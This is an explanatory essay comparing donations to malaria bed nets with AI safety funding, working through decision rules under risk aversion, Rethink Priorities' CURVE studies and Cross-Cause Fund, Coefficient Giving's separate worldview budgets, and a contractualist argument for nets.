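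Both sides call their choice "robust", and each can be right in one sense. Nets are robust in that they do some good whether or not AI safety work succeeds, while AI safety can be robust in that the donor is never very far from the best available result. Neither claim supports a choice until the person making it says what counts as acceptable and which scenarios are in the table. Nets score 5 in every column only because the table leaves out their long-run effects. If nets could score as low as −60, as in the example by Kollin and colleagues, and the AI programme's scores stayed the same, even a donor who used maximin would choose the AI programme.

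### Offsetting the possible harms

A donor who dislikes every option can sometimes combine them. If the AI programme might backfire by speeding up AI development, the donor could also fund work on rules that slow down risky development. That work would be most valuable if the programme backfires, and might do slight harm if the programme works, by delaying the benefits of AI.

| Gift | AI programme works | AI programme does nothing | AI programme backfires |
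|---|---|---|---|
| AI programme only | 100 | 0 | −50 |
| Work on rules only | −10 | 0 | 80 |
| Half to each | 45 | 0 | 15 |

The combined gift does no harm in any scenario. Splitting the money between the AI programme and nets would score 52.5, 2.5 and −22.5 in the three scenarios, which reduces the possible loss but doesn't eliminate it. None of this gives a donor who maximises expected value a reason to split.

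Minimax regret favours combinations. If only nets and the AI programme are available, putting about 63% of the money into the programme minimises the largest regret, at about 35, compared with 55 for the programme alone and 95 for nets alone. But the ranking of two options can depend on whether a third is available. If the donor can also fund the work on rules, the largest regret rises to 130 for the programme alone and stays at 95 for nets, so minimax regret now ranks nets above the programme, although neither has changed.

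A donor who worries that saving children will increase the population too much could also hedge, by giving part of the money to family planning. Mogensen considers such programmes as an alternative to nets for these donors. In the earlier example, nets were worth between −60 and 15 and the wish was worth 6. Suppose that spending a fifth of the gift on family planning keeps the chance of running out of resources at 30%. The child's benefit falls from 10 to 8 and the total is 13 on every probability function, so the maximality rule excludes Make-A-Wish.

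But the hedge has to work almost perfectly. If it removed only 90% of the possible increase in risk, the total could still be as low as 5.5, and the donor would again be free to choose the wish. Mogensen doubts that any programme has evidence that strong and no serious side effects. If a larger population turns out to be good, family planning would cancel a benefit instead of a harm. Hedging also doesn't address DiGiovanni's worry, because a donor can only offset harms that somebody has already thought of.

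## How do the rankings change when risk attitudes are put into the numbers?

The examples so far applied each risk attitude to one or two hypothetical donations. In October and November 2023, Rethink Priorities published CURVE ("Causes and Uncertainty: Rethinking Value in Expectation"), a series of studies that scored the same projects under several attitudes. CURVE is the fullest published test of how risk attitudes change the rankings, but its inputs are three years old and its main study covers existential risk in general, not AI risk specifically.

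### Twelve imaginary projects

The main study is Laura Duffy's near-term comparison for Rethink Priorities, which counts only the next 120 to 180 years. It compares nets with twelve hypothetical projects, each spending $100 million on reducing existential risk. Duffy described each project with four numbers:

1. the chance that it changes the risk at all
2. the chance that a change is for the better
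3. the size of a harmful change compared with a helpful one
4. the basis points it removes per $1 billion if it helps

The table shows five of the projects. The last two columns give the results under plain expected value.

| Project | Any effect | Effect is good | Harm relative to benefit | Basis points per $1 billion if good | Expected basis points per $1 billion | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
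| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.1 to 1 | 0.5 to 5 | 0.15 | 13 |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 5 | 1.6 | 188 |
| 5 | 90% | 55% | 0.1 to 0.6 | 1 to 10 | 1.5 | 200 |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 0.1 to 0.6 | 5 to 15 | 7.2 | 844 |
| 9 | 20% | 55% | 0.1 to 1 | 50 to 150 | 6.9 | 806 |
| Nets (Against Malaria Foundation) | | | | | | 19.1 |

Project 4 shows how the numbers combine. If a success removes about 2 basis points per $1 billion on average, and a failure adds about 0.3 times as much, the expected reduction is:

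0.9 × (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 2) = 1.6 basis points per $1 billion

Eight billion people living for 150 years would have 1.2 trillion years of life in total. One basis point of that is 120 million years, so a project that removes one basis point of risk per $1 billion saves about 120 years of life per $1,000. By this measure, a project is as cost-effective as nets if it removes roughly 0.2 basis points per $1 billion, and ten times as cost-effective at about 1.6, close to the threshold of 1.5 that Duffy reports.

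All the projects except project 1 beat nets on expected value. But Duffy considers projects 10 to 12 implausible, because they remove between 55 and 567 basis points per $1 billion. Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, reports that researchers typically expect an effective project to remove 0.1 to 10. The other nine projects, which I'll call plausible, avert between 13 and 844 DALYs per $1,000.

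The list leaves out the most pessimistic estimates. Jones's baseline implies 0.0009 basis points per $1 billion, or about 0.1 DALYs averted per $1,000 on Duffy's scale. A donor who believes that figure should buy nets even when maximizing expected value.

Because the inputs are rough, Duffy calls two causes "cost-competitive" if neither is ten times as good as the other. By this standard, nets are competitive with projects 1 to 3. A donor who maximises expected value might still care that project 3 averts nearly five times as many DALYs as nets.

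### The scores under each attitude

Duffy scored the same projects under several rules. Two of them represent difference-making risk aversion, where a project gets credit only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The rank-based rule applies Buchak's formula to the project's own effect. The stakes-based rule, which Duffy adapted from work by Bottomley and Williamson, gives a bad outcome extra weight according to how bad it is.

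A more lenient rule credits a project for reducing the chance of a catastrophe, whether or not one would have happened, but gives extra weight to the least favourable estimates of that reduction. This is a form of ambiguity aversion about one's own effect. Another rule applies Buchak's formula to the overall state of the world.

The table converts Duffy's published scores, which are rounded powers of ten, into approximate units per $1,000. The units can differ between columns, so each project is best compared with nets in the same column.

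| Project | Expected value | Difference-making, rank-based (mild) | Difference-making, stakes-based (mild) | Ambiguity about own effect (stronger) | Bad world states (moderate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | −8 | −8 | −13 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 188 | 2 | 30 | 130 | 25 |
| 5 | 200 | −60 | −40 | 40 | 25 |
| 7 | 844 | −16 | 100 | 630 | 130 |
| 9 | 806 | −500 | −500 | −400 | 130 |
| Nets | 19 | 20 | 16 | 16 | 20 |

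Under the rank-based rule, no plausible project beats nets. Project 4, the closest, scores a tenth as much. The donor in this column is only mildly cautious: they would need a 3% chance of saving 1,000 people to give up saving 10 for certain, whereas someone who maximises expected value would accept any chance above 1%. If the risk function is a power of p, as in the earlier examples, the exponent is about 1.3.

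On the rough figures above, project 4 has about one chance in 62,000 of preventing a catastrophe and one in 1.9 million of causing one. With an exponent of 1.3, the weights are:

Preventing a catastrophe: (1 ÷ 62,000)^1.3 = 1 in 1.7 million

Causing a catastrophe: 1 − (1 − 1 ÷ 1.9 million)^1.3 = 1 in 1.5 million

Project 4 is 30 times as likely to prevent a catastrophe as to cause one, yet the harm gets slightly more weight. It still has a small positive score, perhaps because Duffy also credits projects for preventing smaller catastrophes. A $5,000 gift would do even worse because it is 20,000 times smaller than the project. The weight on success per dollar would be about 20 times lower, while the weight on harm per dollar would stay the same.

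The rank-based scores also change strangely as projects become more powerful. Projects 4, 6, 7 and 10 differ only in how much risk they remove when they work, but score about 2, 0, −16 and 400. A more powerful project does more damage if it backfires, and the rule counts that damage at full weight from the start. The weight on success catches up only once success is much more likely. It is hard to see why a donor should prefer weak or extremely powerful projects to those in between.

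Projects that are likely to help do better under the stakes-based rule. Projects 4, 6 and 7, which have a 90% chance of doing good if they have any effect, score about two, four and six times as high as nets. Projects with a 45% chance of backfiring have negative scores under both difference-making rules, so the donor would rather do nothing than fund them. Project 5 has a slightly higher expected value than project 4, but it scores −40 while project 4 scores 30. The chance of backfiring matters more here than the expected size of the benefit, and it is one of the hardest inputs to estimate for AI safety.

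Ambiguity aversion about one's own effect helps nets much less. Even at the stronger of the two levels tested, six of the nine plausible projects beat nets, and project 7 beats them by a factor of about 40. The three projects that turn negative combine a 20% chance of any effect with a 45% chance of backfiring. Duffy writes that only projects 6 and 7 beat nets at this level, but the scores in the study's table also put projects 3, 4, 5 and 8 ahead.

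Aversion to bad world states narrows the gap between the projects and nets. Project 4 falls from ten times as good as nets to about 1.3 times, and project 7 from 44 times to about six. Only projects 2 and 3 beat nets under expected value but no longer do so with this aversion. If the donor is also strongly averse to ambiguity, projects 6, 7 and 8 still beat nets, project 4 ties with them, and projects 1, 2 and 9 turn negative.

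It is puzzling that the projects' scores fall by a factor of five to ten while the score for nets barely changes. In the earlier example with r(p) = p², the same attitude nearly doubled the value of preventing a catastrophe, and Duffy's summary also describes existential risk work as improving relative to other causes under this attitude.

One difference is that the bad states in Duffy's model include ones where hens and shrimp are sentient and suffering, which spreads the donor's caution over several dangers. But this seems unlikely to explain such a large drop. A donor with this attitude should probably give little weight to the size of these scores.

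### How cautious is a cautious donor?

A companion Rethink Priorities report, also by Duffy, tests more levels of risk aversion on fewer projects. It compares a speculative existential risk project with a safer one that has a lower expected value. Each project has two versions, one with effects lasting 100 to 1,000 years and one with effects lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years.

The speculative project with the longer-lasting effect has the highest expected value of anything in the report, at more than 100,000 DALYs per $1,000. Under moderate difference-making risk aversion it has the worst score, below −100,000. A backfire would do as much harm as a success would do good, because both would affect the same huge future.

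Under the rank-based rule, even a mildly cautious donor would not fund any of the existential risk projects in the companion report. Mildly cautious here means that the donor needs at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000 people to pass up saving 10 for certain.

Many people seem to be at least this cautious. In a comment on Rethink Priorities' announcement of a later model, Duffy says that the moderate level came from intuition and a Twitter poll. About a third of the risk-averse respondents wanted a chance above 5%. That threshold corresponds to an exponent of about 1.5, the same as in Pettigrew's example.

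A Twitter poll is weak evidence about people in general, and it doesn't show that respondents would be as cautious when choosing between bed nets and catastrophe prevention. Someone might refuse a 2% chance of saving 1,000 strangers and still want society to spend heavily to reduce a 1% risk of extinction, because in the second case they are thinking about the world rather than their own success.

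Some global health programmes are risky too. Duffy included a campaign for road safety laws in poorer countries, with about a 24% chance of success and roughly the same expected value as nets. Low to moderate aversion to making no difference cuts the campaign's value by at least half. A donor who chooses nets for their reliability therefore has reason to reject some other health programmes too.

Campaigns to get hens out of cages were the most robust option in the CURVE studies, ahead of both nets and existential risk work. They averted the equivalent of 1,132 DALYs per $1,000 in the main study, or 73 if hens can feel much less than Rethink Priorities estimates. Both figures exceed the figure for nets under every rule in Duffy's main table. The result depends on how a hen's suffering compares with a human's, which donors dispute as much as they dispute AI risk.

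### Simulating the whole comparison

Rethink Priorities released the Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model in November 2023. It lets users enter their own range for each assumption, such as the cost of a project or the length of humanity's future. The model draws 150,000 random combinations from these ranges and calculates a result for each.

The model also determines at random whether the project works in each run. If a project has a 30% chance of failing, the model records no benefit in about 30% of the runs, rather than reducing the project's value by 30%. This matters for risk-averse donors because an average doesn't show how often the money achieves nothing.

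For existential risk projects with a long future, 150,000 runs are far too few for a stable estimate. The estimated value swings between positive and negative each time someone runs the model. Suppose a project changes whether a catastrophe happens in one run out of a million, preventing it in 70% of those cases and causing it in the other 30%. A batch of 150,000 runs has an 86% chance of containing no such case, which makes the estimate zero. Otherwise the estimate usually reflects a single enormous gain or loss. A billion runs would contain about 1,000 cases, with roughly 400 more gains than losses, and the estimate would stabilize.

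The expected value therefore exists, but it is a poor guide to what any one project will do. One commenter on Rethink Priorities' announcement asked why the model uses random draws when it could calculate the average directly. The team replied that simulations can handle more complicated models. Michael Dickens, who helped build the model, later wrote code for the direct calculation.

The value of existential risk work depends far more on how long humanity lasts and how fast it spreads through space than on the other inputs. If users allow for rapid expansion, the expected value becomes extremely high almost regardless of how small a chance they give it. Some ordinary projects also get much of their expected value from rare combinations of extreme inputs.

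With its launch settings, the model estimated that an AI safety project costing $8 billion to $28 billion would avert 154 DALYs per $1,000, about seven times as many as a health programme at GiveWell's funding bar. The project had no effect in more than 99.6% of the runs. Leaving out the most extreme 0.1% of results reduced the estimate to 27, and leaving out the most extreme 1% reduced it to zero.

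A user's choice of where a range ends can therefore decide the comparison, although the user may have picked the end almost arbitrarily. The model also draws each input independently, and Rethink Priorities warns that hidden links between inputs could reverse its results. Suppose a project prevents a catastrophe 70% of the time it matters and causes one 30% of the time. Humanity's future is equally likely to be worth 1 or 1,000. If the chance of backfiring is the same in both cases, the average value is:

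0.4 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1,000) = 200

Now suppose the project never backfires when the future is small but backfires 60% of the time when the future is large. The overall chance is still 30%, but the average becomes:

0.5 × 1 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.6) × 1,000 = −99.5

Such a link could exist for AI if safety projects might accidentally speed up the same technology that lets humanity spread through space, but nobody knows whether the link exists.

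### Objections to the default settings

The model's default horizon is 1,000 years. Commenters objected that this is too short for people who care about the far future and too long for those who want a case that doesn't depend on it. The team was divided and described the choice as a compromise.

One commenter thought the model might undervalue work on the long-term future by a factor of more than 10²⁰, because surviving the time of perils could be worth 10⁷⁰ happy lives. Another replied that with today's population, a future that large would require an extinction risk of about 10⁻⁶⁰ per century. Thorstad makes the same point about Bostrom's estimates, which are far smaller.

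Extending the horizon also makes the comparison lopsided, because the model then counts the effects of existential risk work over thousands of years but still leaves out the long-run effects of nets.

Several critics objected to the inputs for AI. One was surprised that spending more than $8 billion had only a 3% chance of success. The team replied that the technical problems might be too hard for money to solve, or easy enough to solve without extra money. They added that companies and governments might not adopt a solution anyway. Another critic noticed that the huge project was more likely to fail than a small one, and the team agreed that this looked wrong.

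The defaults also gave similar scores to natural disaster prevention and AI safety. The team explained that much of the value of the disaster work came from preventing smaller catastrophes, and advised users to put very little trust in the defaults. The team had planned to supply well-founded numbers but could not agree on them. A critic replied that many users will keep the defaults despite the warnings, which seems likely. The model is more useful for finding which assumptions matter than for ranking causes.

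### Which way do the studies lean?

Duffy lists assumptions in the main study that favour existential risk work. It assumes that all twelve projects do more good than harm on average, that a backfire is never larger than the corresponding success, and that even the conservative projects have a 20% chance of changing the risk. Other assumptions favour nets. For example, the study ignores almost all the ways a health programme could do harm and assumes that $100 million has some effect. The short horizon also favours nets, though Duffy chose it as a test.

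The main study doesn't account for diminishing returns, which matter more now than in 2023. At GiveWell's current funding bar, averting a death costs about $11,000. That is roughly 6 DALYs per $1,000, a third of Duffy's figure for nets. But Manifund's rough totals for AI safety funding more than tripled between 2025 and 2026, so an additional dollar there probably does less good too. Unless the two declines are proportional, the ratios in the tables are out of date, and it isn't clear whether they are now too high or too low.

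JKM (2023), in *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, praises the studies for showing that existential risk work has overwhelming value only under particular assumptions about the future. JKM is less convinced by the alternatives to expected value, because risk aversion can lead to plainly bad choices and doesn't avoid fanaticism. JKM prefers to weight each decision theory by its probability of being right, and expects existential risk work to rank highest if expected value gets most of the weight.

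Duffy's numbers show both the force and the weakness of that approach. Suppose a donor gives expected value a 60% chance of being right and the rank-based rule 40%. The averages are:

Project 9: 0.6 × 806 − 0.4 × 500 = 284

Nets: 0.6 × 19 + 0.4 × 20 = 19

The donor funds a project that is far worse than doing nothing under the cautious rule. But the sum assumes that units from two different rules are interchangeable, and Duffy warns that they may not be. With a different conversion rate, the donor could fund bed nets instead.

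JKM also points out that the studies model existential risk work in general, and that particular projects might escape the criticisms. If the first very capable AI systems permanently set humanity's values, influencing that moment could have a lasting effect that ordinary efforts to prevent extinction lack. JKM acknowledges that this is speculative, and such a project would still need a low chance of backfiring to satisfy a cautious donor.

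Clatterbuck likewise suggests using the results to choose among projects within a cause. Governance and testing of AI systems seem fairly safe under all three kinds of risk aversion. A pause in AI development seems riskier because less careful developers might get ahead, and building new kinds of AI agents looks bad under most kinds of risk aversion. Clatterbuck offers these judgments as guesses, and they depend on what the donor counts as the worst outcome, because a miserable future under an AI dictatorship might be worse than extinction.

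The research made difference-making risk aversion seem less plausible to Clatterbuck. It made ambiguity aversion more attractive, because so much of the value of existential risk work depended on whether a tiny probability was one in a million or one in a billion. Rethink Priorities' leaders decided to keep calculating expected value but also to use risk-averse rules. In May, the organisation launched its Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations using a model that includes several risk attitudes (Rethink Priorities, 2026).

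## How do funders divide money between the two?

Large funders have to spend their money before anyone settles these disagreements. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It spends heavily on both bed nets and AI safety, and it doesn't try to compare them on a common scale.

### Separate budgets

Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) describes how Open Philanthropy handled comparisons that depend on debatable questions. For example, some people think a chicken matters almost nothing compared with a human, and others think it matters 1% to 10% as much, or more. Open Philanthropy grouped such beliefs into *worldviews*, each a set of moral weights, attitudes to risk and beliefs about the future. It gave each worldview it found plausible its own budget and standard, so a grant is compared only with other grants under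 the same worldview.

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* now lists four worldviews. Bed nets fall under Global Health and Wellbeing, which favours evidence, quick feedback and measurable gains, while AI safety falls under Global Catastrophic Risk. The other two cover scientific progress and animals.

The main argument for this is that there may be no common unit of value. Someone who cares about people alive today and someone who adds up welfare over millions of years disagree about what kind of thing matters, so there is no neutral way to convert one's scores into the other's. Coefficient Giving calls this a controversial philosophical position, but it also gives practical reasons that don't depend on that position. The best grants under each worldview run out, and a funder that already works in several areas can change direction quickly if its views change.

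A maximiser of expected value will object to the cost. Suppose a funder gives two worldviews equal credence. On the first, only people now alive count, and $1 million saves 200 lives through nets or 100 through AI safety. On the second, future people count too, and AI safety is 5,000 times as good as nets. If the funder can add lives across worldviews, and ignores the descendants of the children saved, $1 million is worth:

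Nets: 200

AI safety: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,050

By this measure, a funder that gives half its money to nets forgoes almost half the good it could do. Diminishing returns change this little, because if returns to AI safety are logarithmic, total spending on it would have to grow about 2,500-fold before nets became as cost-effective. Coefficient Giving accepts that it will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard", and it agrees that diversifying makes less sense when one worldview looks overwhelmingly better. The disagreement is therefore about whether the calculation above is meaningful.

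Fixed budgets have another problem, which remains even if lives and risk can't be compared. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, considers a funder that spends the same amount on each cause every year while the quality of the available grants changes. Here is an invented example, with risk reduction counted in microdooms (millionths):

| | Next $1 million for health | Next $1 million for AI safety |
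|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 200 lives | 1 microdoom |
| Year 2 | 100 lives | 2 microdooms |

If the funder moves $1 million from AI safety to health in year 1 and moves it back in year 2, it saves 100 more lives and removes one more microdoom than it would with fixed budgets, while each cause receives the same total. The funder doesn't have to decide how many lives a microdoom is worth, so it can't defend fixed budgets by saying that the two are incomparable. It does need to know that AI safety grants will be better next year than this year, which is hard.

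The funder could arrange this trade as a loan between the two budgets. Sempere regards such trading as a workaround, because the terms would depend on how hard each side bargains, and would prefer the funder to estimate relative values directly. Open Philanthropy's workaround was a principle that a funder should give up a modest amount of ordinary good under one worldview when there is an unusually large opportunity under another.

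It is also unclear whether the four worldviews explain the actual split. A donor who counts only people now alive, and who believes that AI safety saves a life for $360, should prefer it to nets even by the health worldview's moral standards. The preference for evidence and feedback keeps AI safety out of the health budget. So separate budgets protect nets partly because the worldviews differ morally and partly because the funder doesn't trust the AI safety estimates enough.

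### Coefficient Giving's money in 2026

In 2026 Coefficient Giving raised the year's allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, nearly double what it had given them in the previous decade. In November it added $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028, of which $2 billion is for malaria. Reid puts the total at $4.5 billion over three years. If all of it went to programmes like bed nets, which cost $5,000 to $11,000 per life saved, it would save roughly 400,000 to 900,000 people. Coefficient Giving expects to commit $1 billion or more to AI safety in 2026, about the same as its health allocation for the year. Much of that health money had yet to reach charities at the end of November, when the year's GiveWell grants stood at $373.4 million.

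Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) describes this growth in health funding as a temporary surge, meant to fund good programmes before new donors arrive and to build organisations that can spend those donors' money well. The growth therefore doesn't mean that Coefficient Giving has changed its mind about which worldview is right. The call offers up to $50 million or more to new health funds that could later attract over $100 million from others. Coefficient Giving is also seeking founders for ambitious AI safety initiatives through *Project Tailwind*.

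Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, described the next wave of AI safety money as dependent on two AI companies' stock market listings. Funders who own shares in AI companies may gain from weak rules, which puts them in an awkward position if they also pay for work on AI policy.

Coefficient Giving has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety and biosecurity. In October it announced that it would give the shares to a malaria charity. According to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), it will donate any such equity immediately as standard practice, so that by default neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures, the Tuna and Moskovitz foundation, keeps a financial interest in the companies.

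The gift takes nothing from the AI safety budget. The stated reason for it is independence, not a judgement that nets are a better use of money. The gift's value is uncertain, and it won't produce cash for some time. It will be worth most if AI companies do well, when other newly rich donors may also want to fund nets. The foundation may still have room for the gift, since it says it could use $4 billion to $5 billion of new money over six years.

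### The strongest individual claim

A donor can also reject the idea that total benefit should decide, as contractualists do when they ask whether we can justify an act to each person it affects. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who developed the best-known version of contractualism, imagines a technician, Jones, who is suffering painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during a World Cup match. Stopping the shocks would interrupt the broadcast for millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks we should help Jones however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint as serious as his and the viewers' complaints can't be added together.

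Bob Fischer applied this to charity in Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF*, where AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation. The argument has three steps:

1. We should prevent a few grave harms rather than a great many tiny ones, as in Jones's case.
2. The same holds for chances of harm. Suppose Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. We can remove Amy's risk or everyone else's. Helping the 200 saves two lives on average and helping Amy saves half a life, but Amy has by far the strongest claim.
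3. Nets reduce some people's risk of death by much more than work on extinction reduces anyone's.

Counting future people doesn't change the result, because the chance that any particular one of them will exist is tiny. Curran likewise argues in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that contractualism is largely incompatible with prioritizing the far future.

The donor's $5,000 can illustrate the third step. On the Congolese figures, a net lowers the risk of death by 0.53 percentage points (0.88% × 1.5 years × 40%), or one in 190, for a child who would otherwise lack one. If $1 billion of AI safety work removes one basis point of risk, everyone's chance of dying falls by the amounts in the third column.

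| Money | Nets: each protected child | AI safety: each person alive | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1 in 190 | 1 in 2 billion | 10 million |
| $1 billion | 1 in 190 | 1 in 10,000 | 53 |
| $20 billion | 1 in 190 | 1 in 500 | 2.6 |

The $5,000 gap shrinks if nobody knows which children will get the nets. If the nets could go to any of 20 million children, each child's risk falls by about one in 30 million, which is still about 60 times the reduction from AI safety spending.

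Although the table assumes there are always more children in equal need, it shows that a contractualist's answer depends on how much money counts as one decision. Fischer accepts that AI safety takes priority if the risk to living people is high enough and the work reduces it enough, but he doubts that most people's beliefs meet that condition. He also allows that a much smaller reduction in risk could be enough if the risk is of something much worse than death, such as decades of torture by a hostile AI.

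The most damaging reply is that contractualism may not recommend nets either. Suppose a patient will certainly die without a $500,000 treatment. The same money spent on nets would save about 100 people, but a strict contractualist would have to treat the patient, because the patient's claim is at least 190 times as strong as any one child's claim to a net.

A milder contractualist can let numbers count when the claims on both sides are close enough in strength. Fischer leaves room for this: contractualists can help 1,000 people who each face a 49% risk of death instead of one person who faces a 50% risk. But to favour nets over the patient, the rule has to let numbers count even when one claim is 190 times stronger than another. A $1 billion AI safety programme gives each person a claim only 53 times weaker than a child's claim to a net, so the same rule would let numbers count between AI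 safety and nets. On these assumptions, AI safety would save four times as many people. The small donor's choice is unaffected, because the claims there differ by a factor of 10 million, which is too much for any such rule.

Contractualism also seems to give people little reason to act on problems that only many small contributions can solve, such as climate change. A donor who finds the view partly convincing could still give it some weight alongside other views, which would count against putting everything into AI safety.

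### The Cross-Cause Fund

Rethink Priorities takes the opposite approach to Coefficient Giving, putting every worldview into one model and letting it produce a split. It launched the Cross-Cause Fund on 20 May 2026, with eight funds as possible recipients. Two work on global health (GiveWell's All Grants Fund and the Lead Exposure Action Fund), three on animals, and one each on AI, nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics. The method works as follows:

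1. Researchers simulate each fund's work thousands to millions of times, which gives a range of possible results per dollar instead of a single figure. At launch they summarised each range in a grid of six time periods, from the first five years to beyond 500, and eight risk profiles, from plain expected value to strong aversion to causing harm.
2. They define worldviews and give each a credence. There were 14 at launch.
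3. For each worldview, they pick the matching risk profile, multiply the fund's results in each period by the weight the worldview gives that period, and apply its moral weights. This produces one score per fund.
4. An aggregation method, which is a rule for combining the worldviews, hands out an assumed $200 million in steps of $2 million. After each step, the recipient's score falls to reflect diminishing returns.
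5. Researchers repeat the fourth step with several aggregation methods and average the results, weighted by their credence in each method.

The choice of aggregation method can matter as much as the facts about nets or AI. Suppose two worldviews have equal credence. The first scores AI safety at 1,000 and nets at 1, and the second scores AI safety at 0 and nets at 1. One method, maximising expected choiceworthiness, averages the scores, so AI safety gets 500, nets get 1 and all the money goes to AI safety. Another, Nash bargaining, picks the split that gives the highest product of the two worldviews' totals:

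All to AI safety: 1,000 × 0 = 0

All to nets: 1 × 1 = 1

Half to each: 500.5 × 0.5 = 250

Nash bargaining therefore divides the money almost equally, and would still do so if the 1,000 were a billion. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* says the fund favours bargaining methods because, under a simple rule, one extreme view can determine how the whole budget is spent.

The launch allocation of 18 May gave 46% to animal welfare, including 13% to the EA Animal Welfare Fund. The remaining 54% covered global health and all the catastrophic risks. Of a $5,000 gift, $2,300 would have gone to animals and $2,700 to bed nets, lead exposure, AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics combined. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, the fund's home page, gives the current split and describes the division among the catastrophic-risk funds as the least certain part.

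Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund* describes a first round of grants totaling just over $700,000, about a third of one $2 million step. With so little money, diminishing returns hardly matter, and a small donor could reasonably give everything to the fund where an extra dollar does the most good. Rethink Priorities instead treats each gift as part of what a $200 million donor would give. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, says it can make sense for small donors to focus on one area.

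The method has already changed. The table compares the launch version with the one that Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* described in November 2026.

| | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation methods | Nine | Six |
| Effect of AI on other causes | One percentage cut to every fund outside AI safety | A separate multiplier for each fund, with extinction risk modelled separately |
| Effects in later periods | One weight per period | One factor for effects that fade and another for cluelessness |
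| Unit of comparison | A year of human life | A year a person lives with disability |

### What AI does to the value of a net

Both versions need a figure for how much AI could change the value of everything else. At launch, this was a 40% cut in the cost-effectiveness of all work outside AI safety. Marcus Davis, who heads Rethink Priorities, said in the comments on the launch announcement that he based the figure on his own judgement and on informally asking several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, some of them at AI companies. He called it an approximation that no rigorous model supports.

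A 40% cut for nets looks high if extinction is the only concern. A child who would live another 70 years without an AI catastrophe would still live 10 if one killed everyone in a decade. A 5% chance of that catastrophe lowers the expected gain from 70 years to 67, and a 25% chance lowers it to 55. The chance would have to be about 47% to justify a 40% cut.

AI could also change the value of nets without killing anyone. If it led to an excellent malaria vaccine in ten years, nets bought today would lose almost none of their value, because they wear out long before then. The children they save might also live longer and better lives. But a quarter or more of GiveWell's modelled benefit from nets comes from higher earnings in adulthood, and nobody knows what human labour will be worth when these children grow up. Deworming is more exposed to this uncertainty than nets, because its main benefit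 is higher earnings later. The separate multipliers in the November version can reflect such differences and go above 1 for a cause that AI would help.

Davis reported that raising the cut from 40% to 90% barely changed the amount for AI safety but reduced the total for catastrophic risks, because the cut also applied to work on pandemics and nuclear weapons. Donors with cautious worldviews avoid long shots even when the alternatives get worse. For a donor choosing only between nets and AI safety, a 40% cut raises the cost of saving a life with nets from $5,000 to about $8,300, which is a small change compared with the range of the AI estimates.

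The prospect of advanced AI also affects when to give. Rethink Priorities suggests that risk-neutral donors consider saving much of their money, since their investments may grow sharply and new opportunities may appear. It suggests that donors worried about AI safety give more now. In 2026, Coefficient Giving offered $10 million to $30 million for projects to improve health and incomes in a world that AI might transform, according to fundsforNGOs' *RFPs* (2026).

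### Judgement calls in the model

In the launch version, five of the 14 worldviews, which together held 30% of the credence, gave no weight to anything more than 100 years away. Suppose $1,000 given to an AI safety fund produces 15 years of healthy life within a century and 100,000 after that, while the same amount spent on nets produces 20. Under a worldview that ignores the later years, nets score higher, 20 to 15. A weight of just 1% on those years raises the AI safety score to 1,015. Laura Duffy confirmed to a reader that the scores can be this sensitive, and said that using several worldviews limits the effect on the final split. Including the far future may also make some catastrophic-risk funds look worse under a worldview that is very averse to causing harm, as in the CURVE studies.

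The model's treatment of the far future also favours work on catastrophic risks because it assumes a time of perils and leaves out the indirect effects of other causes, such as the descendants of children saved by nets. Duffy defends the different treatment by arguing that researchers have worked out ways to model extinction risk over long periods and mostly agree that reducing it is good. Commenters also questioned leaving out indirect effects on insects and other soil animals, whose numbers change with farming. One, Nick Laing, would leave out both the soil animals and anything 500 years away.

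Another choice works against AI safety. One of the risk profiles in the November version discounts the top 2.5% of simulated results and counts the rest in full. For example, a hypothetical AI safety fund might avert 10,000 DALYs per $1,000 in 1% of simulations and none in the rest, for an average of 100, while nets avert 20 every time. If the discount reduces the top results to a tenth of their value, the AI safety fund scores 10 and loses to nets. If the discount applied only to the top 0.5%, the fund would score 55 and win. Rethink Priorities says that the threshold is a judgement call and that a different one would have produced different results.

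### Who makes the judgement calls?

Rethink Priorities thinks that views on animals, risk and cluelessness matter at least as much to the split as cost-effectiveness does, so Laing asked whose views these were. He had the AI model Claude rank the team's past interests, which leaned strongly towards animal welfare and catastrophic risks. By his account, half the researchers had been strong advocates for animal welfare work, and none seemed to have a special interest in global health. He also noted that Davis used to help manage the EA Animal Welfare Fund, which was getting 13% of the money.

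Davis replied that no organisation in effective altruism is unbiased on this question, including his own, and that the remedy is to publish every assumption. He said the researchers Laing had listed were not the main contributors. The project's leader had started out in effective altruism doing global health research, Davis himself had founded a global health charity, and the organisation's health researchers had commented on the model. He added that many inputs, such as attitudes to risk, have no obvious link to a favourite cause and affect the result in ways that are hard to predict. He asked Laing to point to specific numbers that were wrong.

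Laing answered that he wasn't questioning the quality of the work. Economists as good as Joseph Stiglitz and Milton Friedman reached nearly opposite conclusions, and capable researchers could also disagree over a model with perhaps hundreds of subjective choices. He thought that an organisation with no real rivals in this field had a greater duty to balance its team. Davis agreed that rival models would help, and apologised if his organisation had seemed closed to criticism. He added that supporters of each cause had told him in recent months that the staff favoured the other causes.

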